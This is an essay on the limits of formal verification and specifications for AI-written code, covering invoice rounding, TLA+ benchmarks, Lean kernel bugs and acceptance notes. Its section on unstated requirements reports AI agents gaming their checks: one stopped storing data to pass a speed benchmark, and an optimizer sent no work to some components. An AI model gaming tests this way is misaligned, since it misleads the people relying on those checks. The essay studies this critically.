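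Fluent code can also mislead reviewers. Code with sensible names and a familiar structure used to come mostly from experienced programmers, who knew what to ask about. A model can learn that style from public code without learning the conventions of the company it is writing for. Reviewers may miss this gap, whereas a beginner's clumsy code would prompt them to look for missing knowledge.

### Three lines on an invoice

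Suppose an invoice has three lines of 10.05 each, and the requirement is "tax is 10%, in whole cents". The tax on one line is 1.005, exactly halfway between 1.00 and 1.01. The program could round halves up, or round them to the neighbour whose last digit is even, which people often do so that the errors tend to cancel over many sums. It could also round the tax on each line, or add up the unrounded tax and round the total of 3.015.

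| Rule | Tax on the invoice |
|---|---|
| Round each line, halves up | 3 × 1.01 = 3.03 |
| Round each line, halves to even | 3 × 1.00 = 3.00 |
| Round the total, halves up | 3.02 |
| Round the total, halves to even | 3.02 |

All of these satisfy the requirement. We can write it formally, with the amount a and the tax t both in cents, as

|10t − a| ≤ 5

For a line of 1005 cents, this accepts both 100 and 101. Applied to each line separately, it accepts an invoice total of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 or 3.03. It even allows a program to round identical lines differently.

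Mathematics alone doesn't determine which of these answers is correct. The tax office may prescribe one of them. A customer's software may add up the tax on the lines and reject an invoice that shows three line taxes of 1.01 and a total tax of 3.02.

Trying to prove that two calls to the program return equal results would reveal that someone has to decide how to round. But a fluent model may well write a specification that already makes that decision, for instance by requiring halves to be rounded up on the total. That specification allows exactly one output, so the uniqueness proof succeeds. If the company rounds each line instead, the code will still verify, but some of the company's invoices will be a cent wrong.

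Retrying doesn't help either. Suppose nine tenths of the public invoicing code rounds the total and one tenth rounds each line. A model that follows the common pattern will be right for most customers. For a customer who needs each line rounded, it will probably give the same wrong answer on every try.

The usual Python for one line is `round(10.05 * 0.10, 2)`, which ignores another convention. Python stores these numbers in binary, where neither 10.05 nor 0.10 is exact, and the product comes out as 1.0050000000000001. That is just above the halfway point, so it rounds to 1.01, whereas an exact 1.005 would round to 1.00 because Python's `round` sends halves to even. Experienced programmers avoid the problem by keeping money in whole cents or in a decimal type. A model can learn this convention from the huge amount of public writing about the mistake, but it can't learn there whether one particular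 company wants 3.02 or 3.03.

### Reciting the textbook

Sometimes the model has the information it needs but follows a more common pattern anyway. In an article for SIGOPS, a computing society's group on operating systems, researchers describe asking Claude for a TLA+ specification of the Raft code in Etcd, a data store that runs on several servers. Raft is a published protocol for keeping identical copies of a log on different servers, so that the service survives when some of them crash. Claude's specification parsed, ran in TLC and looked polished, but the researchers then noticed that it was really the one from the appendix of the Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd.

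A specification like that is of little use to etcd's engineers. Researchers have studied the published protocol for years, and the engineers want to know whether the code has bugs where it departs from the paper.

To distinguish a description of the code from a recital of the textbook, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, assembled eleven pieces of system code of between 175 and 5,360 lines. They include locks from an operating system, three implementations of Raft, and the procedure by which the servers of a system called ZooKeeper elect a leader. A model receives the source code and writes a TLA+ specification, which goes through four stages:

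1. **Syntax.** A parser checks the specification. Only those that parse completely go on.
2. **Runtime.** TLC explores the specification. The score is the share of its actions that TLC reaches without an error.
3. **Conformance.** The researchers add logging to the real system, run it, and check whether the specification permits what the logs record. The score is the share of the code's logged actions that appear without a mismatch.
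4. **Invariants.** TLC checks properties that the system should have, such as "at most one thread holds the lock". The score is the share that hold.

The table shows the scores for Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of four models from mid-2025, on the simplest system and on Etcd. The last column comes from the later SIGOPS article, which covers eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1.

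| Stage | Spinlock, Claude Sonnet 4 | Etcd Raft, Claude Sonnet 4 | Newer models, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 100% | 100% | Near 100% for most |
| Runtime | 100% | 25% | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | 100% | 8% | About 46% on average |
| Invariants | 100% | 69% | About 41% on average |

The other three models from 2025 did nearly as well on the spinlock, a lock that waiting threads keep trying to acquire, but none wrote a specification that parsed when given Etcd's code. Claude did better on Etcd when the surrounding software had it translate the code statement by statement and then assemble the pieces. Conformance rose to 15% and invariants to 92%.

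I think those two numbers are far apart because most invariants are about the protocol in general. A specification copied from the Raft paper should satisfy them, because the protocol in the paper is sound. Only a comparison with the running code can show that the specification describes a different program.

SIGOPS explains two of the errors in detail, both from a specification of ZooKeeper's election by a Claude Sonnet model. In ZooKeeper, each server keeps a map from every other server to that server's latest vote, so a new vote overwrites the old one. The specification used a set and added each new vote to it:

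recvVotes′ = recvVotes ∪ {newVote}

Examples in formal methods textbooks often collect votes this way, adding new votes to a set without removing old ones. Suppose there are five servers and a winner needs three votes. If two servers vote for D and then switch to E, the set still contains their votes for D. If one more server then votes for D, the code counts three votes for D, although only one server still supports it.

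The second error is in how the specification handles ZooKeeper's numbered election rounds. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the code first moves the server to round 2 and then processes the message. The specification merged these steps into a single condition and ignored any message from a later round, so it omitted behavior that occurs in every election.

The first error makes TLC report failures that can't happen in ZooKeeper. The second is worse for an engineer using the specification to look for bugs, because TLC never explores those states, so any bug in them stays hidden.

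These scores are already out of date. The group behind the benchmark has since built Specula, an agent that specialises in TLA+, and SIGOPS reports that it gets full marks for conformance and invariants on all current tasks. SIGOPS also reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can now read a repository and decide what to specify. Specula's developers also wrote the benchmark, so they knew exactly what it would test. But a full conformance score means that the specification agreed with the recorded behaviour of real systems, and a specification copied from a textbook would not.

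Conformance covers only recorded runs. In one test, the score for one kind of lock request had no evidence behind it, because the recorded run contained no such request. According to a review of the paper on a distributed-systems blog, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), people had also helped in advance with the most difficult parts of writing a TLA+ specification. The tasks list which actions to include and which details to leave out, and the researchers supplied templates for the invariants.

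### Naur's compiler

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes a similar failure among people. One group had written a well-designed compiler. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the full documentation, the annotated code and advice from the first group. In several important cases, the second group proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's design. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that used the compiler's existing structure, which the documentation had discussed at length.

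Naur concluded that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world and why it is the way it is, and can see how to change the program. Naur thought that nobody could rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and that once the original team was gone it might be better to write the program again.

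Specula's results count against the strictest reading of this. An agent that can read the code and compare its specification with recorded runs can work out in detail how a system behaves. It is less clear that the agent can learn why the system behaves that way. For example, an invoicing program's code and recorded runs show that it rounds each line, but not whether the law requires this, a large customer once asked for it, or a programmer did it without thinking. An engineer who wants to change the rounding needs to know the reason for it.

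### Requirements too obvious to state

A key-value store is a simple database in which the user stores a value under a key with `put` and gets it back with `get`. An AI agent asked to make one faster raised its throughput about sixfold while passing every correctness test. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent stopped storing them. It kept only the number from which the benchmark generated them and recalculated each value on request. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) remark in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that few people would think to state that a store must store what its users supply, and that they had not done so themselves.

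They distinguish two faults in the set-up. The requirements never mentioned keeping arbitrary values, and the tests used predictable values, unlike real use. Fixing one fault would leave the other in place.

A formal specification would have prevented this with one postcondition requiring `get(k)` to return the value from the most recent `put` for k, for every key and value. The agent's trick would fail because a proof has to cover values that nobody can recalculate.

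But a store that keeps everything in memory also meets this specification, and it loses all its data when the power fails. Database users usually expect durability, meaning that stored data survives a crash. Specifying durability takes several more decisions, such as whether `put` may return before the data is on the disk and, if so, how much recent data a crash may destroy. The proof would also have to assume something about the disk, and Krentsel and colleagues note that a real device may not write data the way a proof assumes.

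Krentsel and colleagues also describe an optimizer that had to balance the load between the components of an AI system. It improved its score by sending no work to some of them. The researchers think human developers may be less prone to such solutions because they read requirements with the common sense of their trade. An expert would probably have rejected a database that stores nothing, however fast it was.

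A model can also follow a convention that the customer doesn't have. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that silently drops duplicate refund requests. The rule sounds sensible, and some companies may well have it, but at a company that doesn't, a shopper who returns two identical items might get money back for only one. Like the rounding rule, this error is hard to notice because a reader who doesn't know the company sees nothing odd.

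Software projects also have conventions about their own code. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied their effect in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects, on which a patch counts as correct if it passes the tests. METR asked maintainers of some of these projects to review patches written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often reviewers reject human patches that a project had already accepted.

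Only some of the rejections were about conventions, because reviewers rejected patches for breaking something else or not solving the problem, as well as for code quality. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit in which 7.8% of the supposedly correct patches on this benchmark failed the developers' own tests. The agents in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a new human contributor would. After a comment such as "we don't add dependencies for this", a contributor can fix a patch in a minute.

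### What models already know

Models have learned many conventions. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, models included the requirement that the smallest number in an array be in the array, which was mistakenly left out of the human-written reference.

The best evidence on how far this knowledge goes is the December 2026 study by Anthropic of logic bugs, the kind that break a program's implicit rules. The researchers tried four ways of finding such bugs with a language model:

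- In code review, an agent reads the source code and looks for mistakes.
- In an informal proof, the model tries to show in ordinary prose that the program is correct, and each step that fails points to a possible bug.
- Symbolic execution runs the program on unknown values instead of particular ones, and asks a solver which inputs could break a rule.
- For fuzzing, the model writes extra checks, so that a broken rule shows up even without a crash.

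Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports results for Claude Mythos 5 on a test set of 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in the database SQLite, the compression libraries zstd and brotli, and an image library. The researchers ran each method three times on each bug. In one version of the test, they told the model which rule the bug broke.

| Method | Bugs found when told the rule | Bugs found unaided |
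|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | 21 | 8 |
| Code review | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution | 13 | – |
| Fuzzing | 1 | – |

Without being told the rule, the model found about half of the bugs in code review, so it must often have worked out for itself what the software was supposed to do. When it knew the rule, it missed almost none. This suggests the main difficulty was knowing which rule to check. Some of the gain may also have come from a narrower search, since a rule like "the decoder must never accept a longer block than the header allows" points the model to a few functions.

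The unaided scores are rising quickly. By Antipov's account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the increase may be because the newer models were trained on text about these bugs and their fixes.

Memory can't explain the new bugs, however. The researchers also ran the informal-proof method on the Linux kernel's checker for small programs that run inside the kernel, and found more than 100 cases in which the checker could accept a program it should reject. In one case, the checker applied the rule that a certain pointer is never zero to a comparison of only the pointer's lower 32 bits. Those bits can all be zero, even though the full 64-bit pointer can't. The mistake had been there since 2020, and an attacker could use it to gain higher privileges on the machine.

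The same method found several dozen problems in the Rust compiler. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that the compiler accepts as safe even though the program reads memory it has already freed. The researcher who ran this test isn't a Rust expert and asked people who know the language to confirm the example before reporting it.

These are public programs whose rules are widely known. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) divides bugs into those that break rules for all programs, such as memory safety, and those that break rules for one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". The Rust bug is the first kind. The compression bugs are closer to the second, but compression libraries have published formats, public code and years of discussion. None of the 21 came from a payroll system or a hospital's booking software.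 In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) says that agents lack much of the business context that experienced employees take for granted. Better models won't change this unless somebody gives them the context.

Adding a second model as a reviewer doesn't supply the missing convention either. If both models work from the same requirements, and those requirements don't mention rounding by line, neither has a way to get that information.

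### Getting conventions into the specification

Existing software is often the easiest place to find these conventions. Suppose a company wants to replace its old invoicing program and nobody remembers how it rounds tax. If the program rounds each line, an old invoice with three lines of 10.05 and 10% tax will show tax of 3.03 if halves round up and 3.00 if they round to even. If it rounds only the total, the tax will be 3.02 either way, but an invoice with a single line of 10.05 will show 1.01 if halves round up and 1.00 if they round to even. Two old invoices are therefore enough to identify which of the four rules the program follows, as long as it follows one of them.

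A language model can do this at scale by proposing candidate rules, running them against years of records and listing the invoices that don't fit any of them. A person should review those exceptions, because they may come from a special agreement with a customer, a change in the law or a bug. Without that review, the old program's mistakes would go into the new specification along with its conventions.

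If there is no old program, the knowledge has to come from people. Asking an accountant to list every rule for invoices won't work well. Polanyi's point applies here, and Krentsel and colleagues likewise observe that people can often judge a concrete case more easily than they can state the general rule. It works better to show the accountant invoices with tax of 3.00, 3.02 and 3.03 and ask which ones a customer would send back. Inputs make good cases when several programs that all meet the draft specification give different outputs for them.

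It is worth asking people in different departments about the same cases separately. Krentsel and colleagues mention the instruction "prioritize VIP traffic", which may mean one thing to the networking team and another to the billing team. In a joint meeting, both teams might agree to the instruction without noticing that they interpret it differently.

Past incidents reveal conventions that nobody would have thought to mention. A company may not realize that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent has paid out a four-figure sum. If the developers fix only the code, the next program written from the same specification might make the same mistake, so Krentsel and colleagues propose correcting the requirements and the tests as well. For the key-value store, they would add a requirement that it keep arbitrary values and change the benchmark to use unpredictable ones. They might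 also add a monitor that compares what the store returns with what users put in, and would release the new version to a small group first.

Old bug reports can serve the same purpose. Every fixed logic bug implies a rule that the program broke, and somebody can write that rule down. Mythos 5 did much better when it had the rule, so a list of these rules should also help a model find other violations in the existing code.

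When many programs in a field need the same conventions, a domain-specific language can include them once and for all. This is a small programming language whose terms come from the field itself. A hypothetical one for invoices might look like this:

```
tax 10%
  charged on: each line
  halves: up
```

Its compiler would reject a program without the last two lines, so the author has to make a choice, though it may be the wrong one. An accountant can also read the result. Rust's compiler does this kind of checking for memory errors, which matter to every program, and a domain-specific language can do it for the rules of one trade.

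In Catala, a language for tax and benefit law, programmers place the code for each article of a statute next to the article's text, so that a lawyer can compare the two. They can also write a general rule first and its exceptions separately, as statutes usually do.

Such a language takes work to design, and its designer must already know the conventions. Language models will also have seen few programs in it. Cheng and colleagues extended their benchmark to two less common specification languages, Alloy and PAT, and found that models were less familiar with them than with TLA+. In a language as small as the one above, a short manual and clear error messages should make up for much of this, but they won't help with a convention the designer didn't know. If some customers are exempt from tax and the language has no word for exemption, a model may give them a rate of 0%, although the law may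 require their invoices to be marked as exempt.

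## Deciding what has been shown and whether to accept the code

However carefully people collect the conventions, somebody eventually has to decide whether to put the code into use. The word "verified" doesn't help much with that decision, because people use it both for a library that never crashes under one test harness and for a kernel that prints what it should. Keles wants to give up the phrase "formally verified software" and speak of verifying "X properties of Y". A slightly longer form also covers the assumptions and the checker:

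property P holds of artefact A, under assumptions E, and tool T checked the proof

For xv6, P is the theorem about what appears on the screen, A is the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, E includes the formal description of the processor, and T is Rocq. Leaving out any of the four can mislead readers. Without A, for example, they may assume that the proof still applies after the kernel has been edited.

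### Ten items and three orders

Suppose a shop has 10 items in stock and three customers each order 4. The owner wants a program that handles orders, and says that stock must never go negative. A model writes this specification, where `q` is the quantity ordered, `ok` is whether the shop accepts the order, and `left` is the stock afterwards:

```
method Order(stock: int, q: int) returns (ok: bool, left: int)
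  requires stock >= 0 && q > 0
  ensures left >= 0
```

A program that refuses every order meets it. So does one that accepts every order and never changes the count, which would promise 12 items to three customers while the recorded stock stayed at 10. The missing rule is that the shop accepts an order exactly when enough stock remains, and that accepting it reduces the stock:

```
  ensures ok <==> q <= stock
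  ensures left == (if ok then stock - q else stock)
```

The first order now leaves 6 items and the second leaves 2. The third order is for more than 2, so the program rejects it and 2 items remain. The owner's original property follows from the new rules, because the program subtracts `q` only when `q` is at most the stock.

The owner should still look at this example, because the third customer might have been happy with 2 items. The precondition `q > 0` needs attention too. Without it, an order for −4 items would be acceptable and would raise the stock from 10 to 14. The quantities come from a web form, so the code that reads the form has to check that they are positive.

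Now suppose that 6 items remain and the last two orders arrive at once, on two servers that share a database:

1. The first server reads the stock, which is 6.
2. The second server reads the stock, which is still 6.
3. The first server calls `Order(6, 4)`, accepts the order and stores 2.
4. The second server does the same.

The shop has now sold 12 items. Both calls met their postconditions, and the number in the database never fell below 2, so the database satisfied "stock never goes negative" even though the shop was two items short. The proof covers a single call and relies on the unstated assumption that nothing else changes the stock during that call, which the servers violated. With one read and one write per order, two orders can interleave in six ways, four of which oversell. TLC would find one of these four immediately, while a test that sends one order at a time would miss them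 all.

The usual repair is a database transaction that keeps other orders out between the read and the write. The shop then accepts exactly one of the two orders and 2 items remain, though the specification no longer determines which customer is refused. This adds the assumption that the database keeps transactions apart, which many databases do fully only when the programmer asks for it.

### What else has to be right

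The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to establish what it appears to establish. Each part needs to be examined in a different way.

| Part | What can go wrong | How people examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and definitions | They mean something other than the requirement | Worked examples, a second specification, a careful reader |
| Assumptions about the surroundings | The database or processor behaves differently | Comparison with recordings of the real system |
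| Checker | It accepts a false proof | Other checkers, deliberately false claims, a proof about the checker |
| Logic | It contains a contradiction | Proofs that relate it to set theory |
| Compiler and runtime | The machine runs something other than the source code | A verified compiler, a proof about the compiled bytes, fuzzing |
| Hardware | A chip makes mistakes | The maker's own checks, runs on several machines |

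*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes a lightweight method for grading specifications against recordings of the running system, which can be used to check assumptions about the code's surroundings. In the shop's case, a log of database reads and writes would show whether a second read ever comes between a read and its write.

Dafny has no small kernel like Lean's, so its users have to trust the program that generates the proof obligations and the solver that checks them. Regehr and Livinskii explain how to test such tools in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*. They test Alive2, which checks whether a compiler may replace one version of a function with another. Users discover false alarms when they investigate the errors it reports, but nobody investigates when it wrongly approves a replacement. To find these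 wrong approvals, Regehr and Livinskii generate a random function, alter it slightly, run both versions, and keep the pair only if the results differ. If Alive2 then approves the replacement, it has missed an alarm. The same method works for Dafny, using programs known to violate their specifications.

An inconsistency in Lean's logic is the shop's smallest concern. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino, 2026) cites earlier proofs that this logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory is consistent with an added axiom about infinitely many extremely large sets. A contradiction in that theory would astonish mathematicians, and they would find it long before it caused the shop to sell an item it didn't have.

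### Four questions for AI-written Lean

Xena lists four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. Artificial Wasteland is a website with AI-written text and proofs. Its *The Footprint Moved* applies the questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site and finds problems under three of them.

The first question is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. Checking this can take an expert a long time. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, for example, relies on over 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. The site Artificial Wasteland corrected thirteen of its own sentences, which had claimed more than the files proved.

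The second is whether the code compiles. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine ran out of memory. He made no claims about the proof until he had compiled it on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also used a sandbox on his own machine, because compiling unknown Lean code can run commands that delete files. Two of Artificial Wasteland's files had stopped compiling under newer releases of Lean, and only one of its 25 sets of instructions named the release to use.

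The third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated, without extra axioms. Eight of the website's theorems had come to depend on the axiom of choice, although nobody had edited the files. Lean's automatic search had started finding a different library proof of a small fact, and that proof used the axiom. The change was harmless because choice is one of Lean's three standard axioms, but it contradicted the claim on most of the pages that their proofs didn't use it. Anyone who accepts the code should therefore record the version of the checker.

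The fourth is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. All 26 files passed the official kernel and every other kernel that Artificial Wasteland tried.

Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and recommends a tool called comparator for them. It works as follows:

1. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, called the challenge, with `sorry` in place of a proof.
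2. Comparator builds the model's file in a sandbox, where it can't damage the machine.
3. It exports the finished proof as data and replays the data through the kernel outside the sandbox.
4. It checks that the proved statement is the one in the challenge, and that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.

The instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, require that nobody has compiled the model's file beforehand, because compiling it might have altered the challenge. Running Comparator answers the third question and, with a second kernel enabled, helps with the fourth. A person still has to answer the first.

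### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof was wrong, even though it contained no `sorry` and the kernel accepted it.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the cause. Lean users define a data type by listing the ways to build its values. A tree, for instance, may be a node that holds a list of trees, so that the type being defined appears inside another type. The kernel handles such definitions by generating an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its values used, the parameter vanished from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked whatever the user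 had put there. A nonsensical expression in that position could lead to a proof of "false", from which anything follows.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "false" and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. But a second checker called nanoda, written separately in Rust, had also accepted the Collatz file. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, blame blind spots that the two checkers shared. By de Moura's account, the two bugs were unrelated, and the copy of nanoda was a week old. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug that let the proof through. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its code for such types is a port of the kernel's. A second checker therefore helps most when its developers wrote it independently and the user keeps it up to date.

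In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had passed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in security to find several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The researcher was deliberately searching for mistakes, so this doesn't refute Paulson's point about past experience, but it shows that a second checker can catch such errors.

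Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and proved it consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, but it assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and it depends on the official kernel, which checked it. Lean's compiler or runtime could still have a bug, so con-leche also has a version in Rust. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used such a bug, in Lean's string handling outside the kernel, to make Lean's editor mark a nonsensical proof as checked.

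When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people rushed to check it with the proof checker con-leche. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). For the shop, a bug in Lean's kernel is a far smaller risk than two customers clicking at the same moment.

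### An acceptance note

Suppose the shop's programmers add the transaction and the check on the web form. Before the program goes live, they could write a note like this one, in which the details are invented:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Artefact | `orders.dfy`, version 14, and the C# program that Dafny 4 compiled from it |
| Proved | For any stock of zero or more and any quantity above zero, `Order` accepts exactly when the stock is sufficient and returns the correct remaining stock. Dafny checked the proof |
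| Assumed | The database keeps transactions apart. Dafny, its solver, the C# compiler and the servers work correctly |
| Tested | The web form refuses zero, negative and non-numeric quantities. In 100,000 pairs of simultaneous orders on the real database, none oversold |
| Reviewed | The owner went through the example with 10 items and wants the third customer to get nothing. A programmer who didn't write the postconditions read them |
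| Left open | Whether two clicks mean two orders. Returns, cancellations, and items that break or go missing |
| Repeat the checks | After any change to the file, the database settings or the version of Dafny |

The note is longer than the code, but each entry tells the reader something that "verified" wouldn't. The entry on simultaneous orders is in the "tested" row because nobody proved anything about the database. If one random pair in 100,000 triggered a fault, 100,000 pairs would still miss it with probability

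(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%

A million pairs would miss it with a probability of about 0.005%.

Whether to accept the code depends on how much harm a failure would do. If the shop sells mugs, overselling means an apology and a refund, and the owner can reasonably accept the program with all those questions unanswered. A hospital pharmacy using the same code would have an equally good proof, but it would first have to settle what happens when an item breaks, since a nurse may depend on the count.

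Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) separates the same kinds of evidence for a whole web application. Official test suites show that the server and the website do what they should. The author labels the few things that are proved as "propositions", and Lean rechecks them at every build. The author answers "Partly" to the question of whether such an app can be correct by construction.

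### Choosing evidence for each component

One program usually needs several kinds of evidence, because its components differ in how easily people can say what correct means.

| Component | Suitable evidence | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast version of a slow, clear routine | Proof that the two are equivalent | It covers every input, and the slow routine is already the specification |
| File format or network protocol | Proof of conformance to the published standard | Many people have already argued over the standard |
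| Old library that reads untrusted files | Proof of a safety property, such as no crashes | One short property fits every such library |
| Large system with a small formal model | Randomised comparison of the formal model with the code | It reaches code that would be too costly to verify |
| Screens, error messages, speed | Ordinary tests | They run on the real machine, and people can judge the results |
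| Forecasts, business rules, anything new | Observation in use | Only use shows whether the program serves its purpose |

Code has held up well where people have managed to prove equivalence. Random testing found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in Clang but none in CompCert's verified passes, as Keles notes in a December 2025 post.

The same post recommends randomised comparison for programs that have to be fast. Proof assistants often define a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, which makes proofs easy but makes adding large numbers slow, because addition proceeds one unit at a time. So developers write a simple version and prove it correct, write a fast version for customers, and compare the two on the same random inputs. The developers of Cedar, a language for access rules, work this way. The comparison can miss rare differences, but developers can optimise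 the fast version without having to verify it. A formal model is useful for this comparison even without a proof, and Tolmach and Klaus add regression testing and code generation to its uses.

Speed is better tested than proved. A proof about running time would need a formal model of the processor's caches and of how it predicts which instructions come next, and every processor is different. It is much easier to run the program on both machines and time it.

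In *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, Helwer (2026) estimates that exploring a design's states with a tool like TLC has given perhaps 80% of the confidence of proving the design correct, for 20% of the effort. Helwer thinks this may no longer hold now that companies sell automatic proofs. TLC still has the advantage of showing how a wrong design fails, which a failed proof may not.

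Seeing software work well in use can justify accepting it, even when nobody knows how to prove it correct. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, give the example of reverse Cuthill–McKee, a numerical algorithm. Engineers used it for years because it worked much better than the original Cuthill–McKee algorithm, before anyone could prove why. Software in general has a similar history. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, repeats Tony Hoare's question from two decades earlier about why programs had kept growing when experts had predicted that bugs would make large systems impossible without formal methods.

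### How much should a proof count?

De Millo and colleagues are also the best-known opponents of program verification, which they thought was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read its proof, retell it, generalise it and use it. Nobody would read a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program, so people could only believe the proof blindly. They also thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, and the answer for a real program would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

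That prediction has failed, as the proofs about xv6 and the 123 libraries show. Yet in November 2026, the month the Riemann hypothesis was proved, DeMillo and Lipton wrote that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) gives the best reply to the argument about reading, arguing that once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists. Langley allows two exceptions: somebody has to repair the proof when the code changes, and a very complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory. DeMillo and Lipton complain that an unreadable proof transmits a single bit of information. This is a fair complaint from mathematicians, who want to learn from proofs, but the shop only needs to know whether the right statement has been proved.

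Their doubts about the statement are harder to answer. The 1979 paper points out that the step from an informal requirement to a formal specification is itself informal. DeMillo and Lipton illustrate this with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a picture frame the result is 0, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that excludes such cases. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. But their result covers all possible texts, and in this particular case the shop's owner can quickly settle what happens to the third customer.

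The 1979 paper also warns that people who believe a system can't fail remove its safeguards. It quotes the designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, who made no special provision for errors because "Runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs." For the same reason, the shop should keep counting the stock on its shelves even if Dafny accepts the code.

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, reconsiders the 1979 paper in light of AI coding. According to Aktagon's summary of the same title (2026), Gavran thinks automation has made the paper's technical objections outdated, but still agrees that translating requirements is unreliable and that reliability takes more than proofs. The 1979 authors objected that a specification loses its value as a check once people revise it to fit the program. Gavran answers that when the two conflict,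 a person decides which one to change. Gavran also faults the authors for considering only full verification, since even a partial specification can improve a design.

Gavran dismisses the fear that a stamp of approval would weaken people's understanding, arguing that this fear assumes the worst about engineers. That argument is less convincing, since even the xv6 researchers took a while to notice that their theorem about power failures was vacuous.

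Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that proofs would become easy to produce and that writing the specification would become the hard part, and this has largely happened. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than code written by hand. He also says that writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand, which was a fair comparison when people wrote proofs by hand. The strongest reply is that some specifications are about as large as the system they describe. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which has more than 3,000 pay rates. Kleppmann could answer that it is still worth proving that code meets a partial specification, such as one requiring that nobody is paid twice.

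De Moura, who created Lean, sees machine-checked proofs as a way to trust code regardless of who or what wrote it. In an interview, Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, he says that to trust a Lean result, people need to trust only the kernel, and that they can recheck the proof with other checkers. DeMillo and Lipton reply with Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that inspecting a checker's code is never enough, because every checker runs on a compiler and an operating system that somebody else wrote. Using more kernels doesn't remove this problem, but a false proof would then have to pass several programs built with different compilers. A more serious objection for software is that even a perfect kernel would have accepted the specification that lets the shop refuse every order.

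Keles finds a bug report easier to judge than a proof, because a person can try the one input it describes. A proof makes a claim about every input, and a mistake in any definition or formal model can invalidate it. Readers used to rely on the reputation of the few researchers who published such proofs, and on years of review by others. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand, so reputation no longer offers much protection.

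Bug reports reveal only the bugs that somebody has found. The shop could process simultaneous orders for a year without overselling and still oversell on the next pair. A bug report can also be hard to judge without a specification. If a customer complains that the shop refused an order for 4 items when 2 were left, the programmer can reproduce the refusal, but only the owner can say whether it is a bug.
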